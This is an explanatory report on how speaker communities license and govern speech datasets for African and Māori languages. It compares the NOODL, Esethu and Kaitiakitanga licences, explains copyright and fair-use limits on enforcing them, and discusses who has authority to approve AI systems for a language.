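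The data are useful despite the small number of speakers. Lelapa AI and its partners trained an existing speech recogniser on nearly eight hours of the recordings. The share of words it got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%, though the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people.

### Three users under each licence

Suppose a university in Nairobi, a company in China and a company in California each want to train speech software on data under one of these licences. The university wants to do research, and the companies want to sell a product.

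| User | Kaitiakitanga | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi university | Needs Te Hiku's permission; may not build Māori datasets | Free; must give credit and share modified data under similar terms, within developing countries | Free; must give credit and share modified data under the same terms |
| Chinese company | Same | Same as the university if China is below the high-income line; rules on sales unclear | Must request a licence and pay a fee |
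| Californian company | Same | Must first provide a benefit chosen by the owner | Must request a licence and pay a fee |

The broadcaster Te Hiku Media judges applicants by their intentions, so a university has no automatic advantage. It might still get a quicker answer if it worked on reviving an Indigenous language. In a 2023 update to *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku said that its team was small and would prioritise requests from Indigenous communities and their supporters.

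Whether the Chinese company has a benefit-sharing duty under NOODL depends on China's World Bank income class, which the Bank revises every July. In the list that applied until the end of June 2026, China was an upper-middle-income country, one class below high-income. Tarkowski noted in April 2026 that the duty did not reach China, and thought this odd for a licence meant to counter the power of large AI companies. The company would have to check the current list. Even if China had become a high-income country, the five-year grace period could delay any claim against a company that was already using the data.

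Lelapa AI's researchers raised a related objection while NOODL was under discussion. They argued for distinguishing Africa from the rest of the world, because power is also unequal among developing countries. They made that distinction in Esethu, under which the Chinese and Californian companies both pay.

Neither way of dividing users deals clearly with subsidiaries. If a Californian company registered and headquartered a subsidiary in Nairobi, the subsidiary would seem to pass Esethu's first test, which has no ownership criterion. CIPIT describes NOODL's favoured users as citizens and residents of developing countries, and it is unclear how this would apply to a foreign company's local subsidiary.

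### How Dholuo speakers came to choose NOODL

Dholuo, also called Luo, has 4.2 to 5 million speakers, mostly in western Kenya. *DhoNam* (2025), from the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, contains 51 hours of Dholuo speech in 26,091 clips. In October and November 2025, 59 adults used their phones to record themselves reading sentences about farming, health, technology and the news. Seven reviewers worked on the dataset. It covers two dialects but includes no speakers aged 60 or over.

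Lilian Wanzare of the Maseno centre led the project. Before the dataset was released, the centre and CIPIT held workshops on intellectual property and how licences differ. Community representatives who had helped make the dataset discussed how to share it and chose NOODL. Contributors had to confirm that they understood how the team would use the recordings and which licence would apply.

This went further than most projects, in which a funder or research team picks the licence. In another workshop, Okorie found that many language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them. Omino, of CIPIT, says the communities were willing to share but felt that openness in its present form was harming them.

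The process also had limits. CIPIT's *NOODL* describes the first group to use the licence as a cohort of Dholuo data collectors. They had a good claim to decide about recordings they had helped to make, but a weaker one to speak for millions of other Dholuo speakers. The institution that gave them legal advice had co-written one of the options. The datasheet does not give the number of representatives or explain how they reached their decision.

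The terms accompanying the dataset are also less firm than the licence. NOODL obliges users in high-income countries to provide a benefit before they begin, whereas the Maseno centre's datasheet "encouraged" them to form partnerships. The datasheet lists language-learning apps, translation software, jobs and scholarships as possible benefits. It sets no minimum and no procedure for agreeing on one, so a company in a high-income country could download the recordings without knowing what it owed.

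Two other conditions are hard to reconcile with the rest. Users must agree not to re-share the dataset, although NOODL allows sharing within developing countries. The terms also forbid models that imitate the speakers, but the intended uses include training software to produce speech. A developer could perhaps satisfy both by blending many voices, but would need to ask whether this is allowed.

### How many datasets use NOODL?

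In an April 2026 report, Tarkowski described NOODL as "a single license applied to a single dataset", meaning DhoNam. Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where owners share datasets on their own terms, lists at least six datasets under NOODL. Five have release dates before April 2026, so the report's count was already too low when it appeared. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the report and helped pay for DhoNam.

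Four of the six datasets come from the Institute of African Digital Humanities and contain material in languages of Cameroon. *Akoose-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2025) combines dictionary entries with recordings and came out ten days before DhoNam. *Mada Narratives* (2026) contains 17 transcribed oral stories, and a companion dataset has 2,154 lines translated from Mada into French. *Mvele_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2026) has 366 clips read by one woman.

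The sixth, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), contains more than 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda. All are in English so far, though Amara Hub plans to add Acholi, Lango and other local languages.

NOODL has spread beyond its first community, but these datasets are only a little over 1% of the more than 470 on the platform, and most are far smaller than DhoNam. Others may exist elsewhere.

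Several owners have also added their own terms. The Mada stories are for research only, and Amara Hub describes its clips as intended for non-commercial use. The Mvele terms forbid generative AI, copying and modification without the owner's permission, which removes much of what NOODL normally allows. Users therefore still have to read the conditions of each dataset that carries the NOODL label. These added terms give communities more control but lose much of the convenience of a standard licence.

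### Could licence fees turn 10 hours of speech into 893?

Rajab and colleagues predict that commercial fees could expand the isiXhosa dataset from 10 to 893 hours in twelve months. In their projection, monthly income starts at 1% of the original dataset's production cost, grows by 20% each quarter, and is spent entirely on new recordings.

These assumptions do not produce anything close to 893 hours. Over four quarters of three months each, total income as a share of the original cost would be:

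3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) = 16.1%

If the original cost covered 10 hours of recordings, fees worth 16.1% of that cost would pay for about 1.6 more hours at the same price, bringing the dataset to 11.6 hours at the end of the year. Reaching 893 hours would require fees about 550 times higher or recording about 550 times cheaper.

Even more generous readings of the projection fall far short of 893 hours. If income grew by 20% every month, it would total about 40% of the original cost and pay for 4 more hours. If fees rose in proportion to the size of the dataset, the dataset would reach about 11.7 hours. Going from 10 hours to 893 in a year requires growth of about 45% a month, so each month's fees would have to cover nearly half the cost of recording the existing dataset again.

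The staffing figures have the same problem. The projection has 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers by the end of the year, when monthly income would be 1.7% of what the original 10 hours cost. Even if the four transcribers split all of it equally, each would earn about 0.43% of that cost a month, so the original 10 hours would have cost at least 19 years of one transcriber's pay.

The paper gives no creation cost and no assumption that closes the gap. It also describes the growth as roughly 50-fold, but an increase from 10 hours to 893 is 89-fold. The 893 hours are consistent with 700 speakers at about 1.3 hours each, close to the average for the original eight. The projection may have started from a hoped-for number of speakers, without enough attention to how fees would pay for them.

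Rajab and colleagues do not report receiving any fees. A foreign company also has less reason to pay now than when they published the forecast in early 2025. Swivuriso, released later that year under an open licence, contains roughly 50 times as much isiXhosa speech and is free, even for businesses. Lelapa AI could still charge for recordings that companies cannot get elsewhere, such as speech from a particular region or profession, but it would need to find buyers before it could pay speakers to make more.

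## Can a community enforce its licence?

A licence has force only when the user needs permission. Okorie and Omino quote a seventeenth-century English judge, who said that a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". If a company may lawfully copy a recording without asking, it can ignore the fee, the benefit-sharing duty and any ban on particular uses. The strength of a community data licence therefore depends on the law behind it, which varies by country and gives less protection as a recording passes from one user to the next.

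### What a community can own

Copyright covers particular works, like a recording, a written story or the wording of a dictionary entry. Nobody owns a language's words, grammar or sounds, so a company can avoid a licence on existing recordings by paying other speakers to make new ones. Copyright can also protect a dataset as a compilation, but it covers only the creative selection and arrangement of the contents. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory because listing names alphabetically took no creativity. A plain word list could go unprotected for the same reason. The European Union (EU) has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but only makers based in the EU can claim it, so Te Hiku Media and the Maseno centre cannot.

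A contract can cover things that copyright does not, such as a promise never to imitate a speaker's voice, but it binds only those who accept it. Okorie and Omino also list data-protection law, confidentiality and technical locks as possible grounds for a data licence. Data-protection law generally gives rights to the person whose voice is recorded, so it helps individual speakers more than their community.

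A community can license only material it holds the rights to. Masakhane released MasakhaNER, a dataset of labelled news articles in ten languages, under an open licence, but the articles for half of those languages came from foreign broadcasters. Without a broadcaster's permission, the licence could cover the labels that speakers added but not the articles.

Many African projects have not settled such questions. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Gordon and Madekufamba) assessed 249 African language projects on 24 measures of governance and rated 37% as high risk and more than half as medium risk. Unclear permissions, ambiguous licences and missing legal justifications often occurred together. A project's funding source and commercial aims predicted clear licensing better than its authors' location did.

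These ratings cover paperwork, not how often anyone misused the data. A dataset without a licence is usually still under copyright, so the missing licence mainly deters careful users, who cannot tell whether they have permission. A company that relies on a legal exception does not need a licence.

### A recording's path from download to model

Suppose a Californian company downloads Dholuo recordings under NOODL, the African licence that requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit first. The owner's position is strongest at this stage, because the company has accepted the terms and also needs permission under copyright. If the company breaks the terms, the owner may be able to sue for both breach of contract and copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court confirmed that a user who ignores the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright.

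An employee then sends the files to a second company. The contract does not bind that company because it never accepted NOODL. Copyright in the recording applies even without an agreement, so the owner can still demand that the company stop copying it.

Next, somebody posts the clips on a public website without the licence. A crawler, a program that gathers web pages automatically, then collects them along with millions of other files. The crawler's operator has not clicked "accept" and may not know that the licence exists. Ignorance does not usually excuse copyright infringement, but the operator may have a defence under an exception for data analysis or fair use.

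Finally, a developer trains a speech recogniser on the crawled files. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the original recordings usually can't be played back from them. European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. The same month, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. Both were first-instance rulings. A speech recogniser transcribes what its user says and seldom reproduces its training clips, so its developer would probably rely on the London court's reasoning.

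In US law, copyright in a sound recording does not prevent someone from making new sounds that imitate it, including Dholuo speech generated by software. A speaker whose voice the software copied would need another basis for a claim, such as privacy law or the contract that the first company signed.

At every stage after the first, the owner also has to discover the use and prove it. A working Dholuo dictation app shows that its maker had recordings of Dholuo speech, but not whose recordings they were. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which may help owners of large collections but is less likely to reveal the use of 51 hours of Dholuo.

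### Exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. Several countries allow people to copy protected works for this purpose without permission. The details of these laws matter a great deal for whether a community can enforce its data licence.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two such exceptions. Universities and other non-profit research bodies may mine works they can lawfully access, and a contract cannot take this right away. A university in Berlin that lawfully obtained Māori recordings could therefore mine them for research even if the Kaitiakitanga licence forbade it. Companies may also mine works unless the owner expressly reserves the right. For online material the reservation has to be machine-readable, and lawyers dispute whether a notice in ordinary prose qualifies. Te Hiku's published explanation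 of Māori guardianship might therefore fail to reserve the right, even if it persuades human readers.

Singapore's 2021 Copyright Act allows commercial analysis of works that the user can lawfully access, and a contract cannot override this exception. Japan allows copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the owner. Guidance from its Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that the owner sells for analysis. Lelapa AI, which charges foreign companies for its isiXhosa speech data under the Esethu licence, would therefore have a better argument in Japan than an owner who gives the same kind of data away.

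Copyright law is national, so whether a community can enforce its licence often depends on where a company copies the data and trains its model. A developer with data centres in several countries can choose one with a broad copyright exception. But the exceptions in both the EU and Singapore require lawful access, so a community that never puts its recordings on the open web keeps more control than one that publishes them with a strict notice.

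### US fair use

The United States has no specific exception for data mining. Courts instead decide case by case whether a use is fair, weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market.

AI companies won two early rulings on books from California trial judges in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) notes that the judges reasoned differently and attached significant caveats. The *Bartz* judge found that training a language model was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not, and the parties later settled. The *Kadrey* judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use. In a July 2026 summary, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering by the plaintiffs. Ohio State University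 Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the US Copyright Office's report on AI training among the main developments of the past year. The Office thought some training would be fair use and some would not, but its view does not bind judges.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, wanted software that could answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many using headnotes (editors' short summaries of the legal points in a case) from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit court of appeals in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held on 29 September 2026 that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was not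 fair use.

ROSS had argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the court gave this little weight because Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Taking less than a tenth of 1% of Westlaw's headnotes did not help ROSS either, since the court treated each one as a complete work. Some ROSS staff had also tried to get into Westlaw by concealing who they were or using other people's accounts. The judges said this counted against the company if good faith still matters in fair use.

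The ruling could help communities more than it helps novelists. People write novels to be read, so a developer can more easily argue that training on them is a new purpose. Lelapa AI made its isiXhosa recordings to train speech software, so a company that trains a speech recogniser on them is using them for their original purpose. If it does so without paying, it also avoids buying a licence that Lelapa AI offers.

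A developer could reply that the California judges refused to treat lost fees for training licences as the kind of market harm that counts against fair use. It could also cite older software cases, in which courts allowed copying that programmers needed to reach parts of a program that copyright does not protect. ROSS could not use this argument because it had some ten million free court opinions to work from. A developer of speech software for Hula could say that the only existing recordings were its only route to the language, which nobody owns. The community could answer that the developer could have hired speakers and recorded them.

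ROSS's software also generated no text of its own, and the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect early tests of how far the reasoning extends. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California. Judge Bibas revised his own 2023 opinion before ruling for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025).

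### Has a community enforced one of these licences?

The published record on NOODL and Esethu contains no example of successful enforcement. In April 2026, Tarkowski still treated it as an open question whether communities could enforce benefit-sharing under NOODL, and mentioned no lawsuit, settlement or payment. Rajab and colleagues, who introduced Esethu, reported no licence fees. The lack of examples is weak evidence about whether the licences would hold up in court, because they are new and cover few datasets. A company might also settle privately or decide not to use the data.

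Cost is a serious obstacle even for an owner with a good case. Thomson Reuters, a large company with its own legal publishing business, sued ROSS in 2020 and was still defending a partial judgment six years later. ROSS closed its service in 2021 and blamed the expense of the lawsuit. Few speaker communities could pay for such a long lawsuit in a foreign country.

The likely award may not justify the expense of suing. Owners of foreign works can sue in the United States without registering their copyright there, but they generally can't claim fixed statutory damages or lawyers' fees unless they registered before the infringement began or soon after publication. Otherwise they must prove an actual loss or the infringer's profits. Okorie and Omino note that owners find damages hard to prove under open licences, and a dataset that most people can download for free has no obvious price. The Dholuo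 team could improve its position by registering its recordings and stating in advance what a company from a rich country owes.

Tarkowski reports that NOODL's drafters see enforcement as partly outreach and education. That approach may work with universities, funders and companies that care about their reputation. It offers little protection against developers who never learn, or don't want to know, where a recording came from.

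### What Indigenous rights add

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, covers much of what copyright leaves out. Article 13 recognises a right to revitalise, use and pass on languages and oral traditions. Article 31 recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and the intellectual property in them. These rights belong to peoples as groups and, unlike copyright in a recording, do not expire.

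The Declaration also relies on free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people can agree or refuse without pressure, before a project starts and with a proper understanding of what it involves. Under Article 11, states should provide redress when someone has taken a people's cultural or intellectual property without such consent.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is not a treaty, and it does not by itself allow a community to sue an AI company. Its force depends mostly on national law. Canada passed an act in 2021 that commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration, and British Columbia passed a similar act in 2019. Both place duties on governments rather than on private developers. New Zealand endorsed the Declaration in 2010 but has no general statute giving it effect, so Te Hiku has to rely mainly on copyright, contract and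 its own control of the data. Kenya and Nigeria abstained in the 2007 vote on the Declaration. Speakers of a large African language may also find it hard to show that they are an Indigenous people in the Declaration's sense.

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization binds the states that have ratified it, but most of them are in Latin America, and it was written long before AI training became an issue. More recent UN statements apply Indigenous rights principles directly to AI. UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI* calls for respect for Indigenous data sovereignty and cites a 2024 General Assembly resolution on human rights in AI, though such resolutions are recommendations to governments.

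Consent can also become binding when a funder, university or archive makes it a condition of a grant or contract. A researcher who ignores that condition may lose the money or access, without anyone having to decide whether the Declaration itself applies.

### Controlling access

A licence is hard to enforce after data has spread, so some communities put more effort into deciding who gets the data. The table compares four ways of doing this.

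| Arrangement | Who runs it | Main costs | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled download | A platform, with terms set by the dataset's owner | Writing terms, checking users and answering requests | Copying after the download |
| Community servers | The community or its organisation | Equipment, security, repairs and technical staff | Training on the service's outputs, or on recordings already public |
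| Data trust | Trustees acting for the speakers | Legal set-up, administration and any litigation | Uses that the law allows without permission |
| Data commons | A body that follows rules agreed by the community | Meetings, staff and long-term funding | Outsiders who obtain the data and ignore the rules |

Mozilla Data Collective, which hosts the Dholuo dataset, uses controlled downloads. Tarkowski describes similar tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. These tools let owners record access requests and monitor use. He regards the extra effort as an advantage because it makes companies contact the people who supplied the data. Owners also get a list of users who accepted the terms, which would be useful evidence in a dispute.

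The design of the barrier can affect the owner's legal rights. US law bans bypassing a lock that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. The record company UMG and the AI music company Udio are arguing over this distinction. The law firm McKool Smith reports that UMG described a scrambling system as a way to stop users downloading, and that Udio has relied heavily on that description in its defence. A dataset owner is therefore probably better protected by requiring a login to listen than by publishing the clips with the download button disabled.

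A community that keeps its data on its own servers can offer a service instead of handing over recordings, as Te Hiku does with Papa Reo. At a July 2026 gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, participants in a programme for Indigenous technologists presented tools designed to run within a community's own network. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) describes one for teachers and another that stores dental records locally. At the same gathering, Krystal Tsosie, a Diné geneticist, argued for keeping health data on ancestral lands and letting community members set the research questions.

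Selling access in this way could bring in regular income, but a small language may have too few paying customers to cover staff costs. A customer could also save thousands of a service's transcriptions and use them to train a competing model. Te Hiku's terms bar this, but it would again have to detect a breach and enforce the contract.

A data trust can help when no one has the authority and money to enforce a licence. Speakers or dataset makers transfer their rights to trustees, who have a legal duty to manage those rights for the beneficiaries. The trustees can negotiate one price for many small collections and can sue in their own name. Pooling rights makes most sense when several communities have similar data and none could afford a lawyer alone. But trustees cannot license rights that the contributors never had, and a poorly chosen board could become another outside body making decisions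 for speakers.

### The data commons programme

A data commons is a shared collection whose community sets the rules for access, use and benefits. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, are promoting the idea for Indigenous languages. They opened applications for a training programme in June 2026 and held a meeting in New York on 22 September. UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October.

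According to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*, the programme will give five or six teams six months of workshops and mentoring, after which they will present their plans to possible funders. The organisers do not aim to create any data commons themselves. Indigenous experts review the applications, and the incubator accepts proof of free, prior and informed consent as evidence of a community's support. The partners say in the application form that they will not collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities.

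Teams will still need to find money for the commons itself. The GovLab's *The New Commons Challenge* (2025), an earlier competition on disaster response and local decision-making, offered two awards of $100,000 each to develop one. It drew more than 175 proposals, many about Indigenous languages and cultural knowledge. Some language projects already use the name "commons". Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a voice project for people missed by emergency systems that work only in official languages or need an internet connection. Two researchers linked to New York University developed it, so the name does not necessarily mean that speakers started the project.

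The programme also creates no new legal rights. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the programme is a dialogue and training scheme, not a binding international framework, and that communities still have less money, technical capacity and bargaining power than the companies they deal with. Microsoft, one of those companies, is among the programme's organisers.

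## Who can approve or refuse a system on behalf of a language?

Most languages have no body with clear authority to approve or refuse an AI system. The Dholuo speakers who chose NOODL, for example, could consent only for their own recordings. Where people do claim authority over a language, it helps to ask who authorised them, whom they answer to, which speakers they leave out and whether anything happens when they refuse.

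### Te Hiku Media's mandate

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the Kaitiakitanga licence, has an unusually clear mandate. Five tribes of New Zealand's Far North own it: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. It began as a radio station in 1990 and has recorded local elders ever since. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) traces the broadcaster's digital work to a May 2013 meeting at a marae (a communal meeting place), where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) summarises these as nurturing the region's language and using new technology to help it survive.

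Te Hiku turned to speech recognition later, when staff found that transcribing the archive by hand took too long. It explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. It then needed more voices, including younger ones. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up for a public campaign called Kōrero Māori and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. They recorded more than 300 hours of speech on the condition that Te Hiku use it only to benefit Māori.

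Consent is less straightforward for the archive, which Te Hiku also used for training. Some of the elders recorded in it have died, and a person who gave a radio interview in 1995 could hardly have agreed to its use in training speech recognition. As guardian of the recordings, Te Hiku has a duty to respect the speakers, their ancestry and their ties to the station. Families have to trust Te Hiku to judge well on behalf of speakers who have died.

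Te Hiku answers to the five tribes through trustees who represent them. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the assembly of Te Aupōuri, one of the five. This gives Te Hiku a direct link to one of its owners but also puts him on both sides when Te Aupōuri judges Te Hiku's work. The New Zealand government also has some influence because it is funding Te Hiku's main language project, Papa Reo, for seven years from 2020.

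### What does 92% accuracy mean?

NVIDIA, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, reports that the system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and bilingual speech with 82%, but describes no test. Jones also gives the 92% figure, again without a method, in RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a press release from Radio New Zealand. Developers usually derive accuracy from the word error rate:

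word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

On this basis, 92% accuracy means about 8 errors for every 100 words spoken, and 82% means about 18.

The closest published test is Te Hiku's own. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes a collection of about ten hours of Māori, English and mixed speech from 37 people. The system's error rate on Te Hiku's test fell from 27% to 10%. The 92% figure may come from a later model or from the Māori part of the test alone. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's control of its language. Te Hiku does collaborate with other developers of Māori speech recognition.

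The choice of speakers also affects the result. Te Hiku gives most weight to four native speakers born before 1930, because its main aim is to restore the sound of native speech. The team accepted slightly worse performance on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech when the model improved on these four.

Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the far-northern dialect. An average error rate can therefore hide poor results in other dialects. For example, if four-fifths of the test speech were far-northern with a 6% error rate, and the rest had a 16% error rate, the overall rate would still be 8%.

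### A model that language specialists held back

Te Hiku sometimes rejects a model even when its error rate has improved. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of Te Hiku's transcription model, meant to stop it losing text when a second person began to speak. It lowered the error rate, but Te Hiku's language specialists found another fault when they read the transcripts. Many native speakers in the north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but this one sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

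The specialists were willing to tolerate a different fault, in which the system confused *ko* and *kua* but the sentences were still grammatical. They would not accept a system that failed on the speech of the five tribes, so Te Hiku held it back. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had weakened the link between the northern *h* sound and the spelling *wh*. They added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori campaign, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. The problem was then fixed well enough for the specialists to approve the release, and the error rate fell again.

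The refusal worked because the specialists and engineers belonged to the same organisation, which could decide not to release the model. But other northern speakers had no direct vote and depended on the specialists to notice the fault.

### Who else speaks for Māori?

In 2018, 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* reported that Te Hiku was offering its tools to Māori developers for free. Other software needs an access token to use Te Hiku's speech service, according to the instructions for *Papa Reo*, a program from the New Zealand language research institute NZILBB. Te Hiku can therefore refuse a user or cut one off.

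Te Hiku has far less power over companies that get Māori speech elsewhere. ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* reports that a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings, which Te Hiku regarded as "indigenous data theft". Te Hiku could warn people not to take part but could not forbid it. General chatbots can also write fluent standard Māori, because their developers trained them on text they had collected without permission.

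Some Māori experts doubt that Te Hiku can speak for the language as a whole. Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, points out that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest when it criticised the translation company Lionbridge, because both wanted to digitise Māori. Māori is an official language that receives public money, and Taiuru argues that it belongs to no person or tribe, nor to Māori people as a whole, and that the priority is for everyone to use it everywhere. Taiuru also calls voice recognition a form of colonisation even when Māori build it, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that nobody can colonise a public language. Still, the objection shows that Te Hiku's mandate is limited, because five northern tribes can authorise work on their own dialect but have no obvious right to decide for other Māori speakers.

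The Māori Language Commission, a state body with a national remit, worked with Google and Vodafone in 2017 on a list of more than 67,000 place names, meant for an app to help people pronounce them. Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) reports that Google later told its partners its voice platform could not recognise Māori. A tribal broadcaster and a national commission can both have good claims to act for Māori and still disagree about working with a company like Google.

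### Conditions on Radio New Zealand's archive

Te Hiku had to seek permission itself when it wanted recordings from Radio New Zealand (RNZ), whose historical material is held by the national audiovisual archive, Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision. RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct conversations with individuals and tribes. In September 2024 the three organisations announced four conditions:

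- Nobody may profit financially from access to the recordings.
- RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that has no restrictions.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed.
- A review will check whether the tools have become better at handling dialects and more accurate, particularly with names that people no longer use.

For the first time, RNZ opened its archive for building AI tools, starting with a selection from a collection that was already public.

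The terms are clearer about reuse of the recordings than about the tools' results. The partners did not announce who would carry out the review or what would happen if the tools still handled other dialects badly. It is also unclear whether selling a transcription service trained partly on these recordings would count as profiting from them. Families could take part in the consultation, but the announcement mentions no right to withdraw a relative's recordings.

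Other archives are also interested in how well the system handles dialects. University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes plans to test it on recordings from the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound, including other regional dialects and songs, and to compare the results with human transcripts.

### A voice for Waikato and Maniapoto

A tribe may want a system that speaks its own dialect, even if one is available in another dialect. *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, a research project outline from the University of Waikato, notes that the high-quality synthetic voice Te Hiku had already made is distinctly northern, and asks what would happen if the tribes of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own.

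Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at Waikato, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built such a voice. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to provide the speech and recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable material. Google paid for some of the work. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Google's offer was unsolicited and that Keegan first thought it might be a hoax. Keegan says that Google set no conditions and claimed no ownership, and that the money allowed the team to pay Katipa fairly.

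When the team asked them to tell human recordings from synthetic ones, 68 fluent speakers were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If they recognised some clips with certainty and guessed the rest, they recognised only about 30% of the clips. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives and knew her voice well.

The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. This cannot be compared with the 10% for Te Hiku's speech recognition system, because the rate for a synthetic voice measures how many words a listener or a transcription program gets wrong when transcribing the voice.

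University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (September 2025) described the voice as almost ready for use, and Te Ao Māori News reported in February 2026 that it was close to public release. By May it was ready, but Keegan did not want to publish the model. He said that under ordinary intellectual property law the voice belongs to Katipa, while from a Māori perspective it belongs to a collective, because her ancestors handed it down. He was discussing guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, but they had not reached an agreement as of the latest public account, from May 2026.

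Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated website hosting and computing power for a year, so people may be able to use the voice online while the model stays private. When the year ends, whoever becomes guardian will need another way to pay for the hosting and computing power.

Choosing guardians through Katipa's ancestry makes sense for control of Katipa's voice, but less so for decisions about the dialect as a whole. A speaker of the same dialect who belongs to a different tribe might have no say, and if the team had recorded someone else, different tribes might now be deciding.

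Some Māori want control at a more local level than the tribe. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it at the marae. A local body is easier to hold to account, but it may struggle to pay for equipment and technical staff.

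### Languages without a recognised authority

Māori have several bodies that could make these decisions. Chair, of the Masakhane Hub, describes cases where members of the same family disagree and nobody has clear authority to decide. Younger people may want to record their language because it connects them to their families, while older relatives refuse because they consider it personal or want to protect the community. Chair wants projects to record such refusals clearly, but warns that they create a "vacuum of governance" because the pressure to digitise the language continues.

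Chair suggests consulting chiefs and state-recognised language councils, which would give a project someone to ask. A chief may know the families concerned but have no authority in the next district. A language council may have a legal mandate for the whole language but answer mainly to a government, which could use speech recognition to monitor its citizens. Chair warns about surveillance and about political tension when a country favours some languages over others. Requiring approval from both a chief and a council would reduce the risk that either abuses its position, but would also let either block a project most speakers want.

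Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a Mixe linguist from Ayutla in southern Mexico, argues that communities have a collective right to decide which technologies to use for their languages. She thinks they should first ask whether they need AI at all, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) contrasts her approach with a UNESCO discussion in October 2026 that was mostly about applications people had already built. It is much harder to refuse a system once someone has spent the money and collected the data.

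Aguilar Gil objects mainly to who owns the technology and what its owners use it for, not to using Indigenous languages in it. She criticises governments for encouraging storytelling apps in these languages but not systems for healthcare or the courts. In an October 2026 column, she wrote that including Indigenous languages in AI would not be controversial if digital technologies were shared goods with fair and free access.

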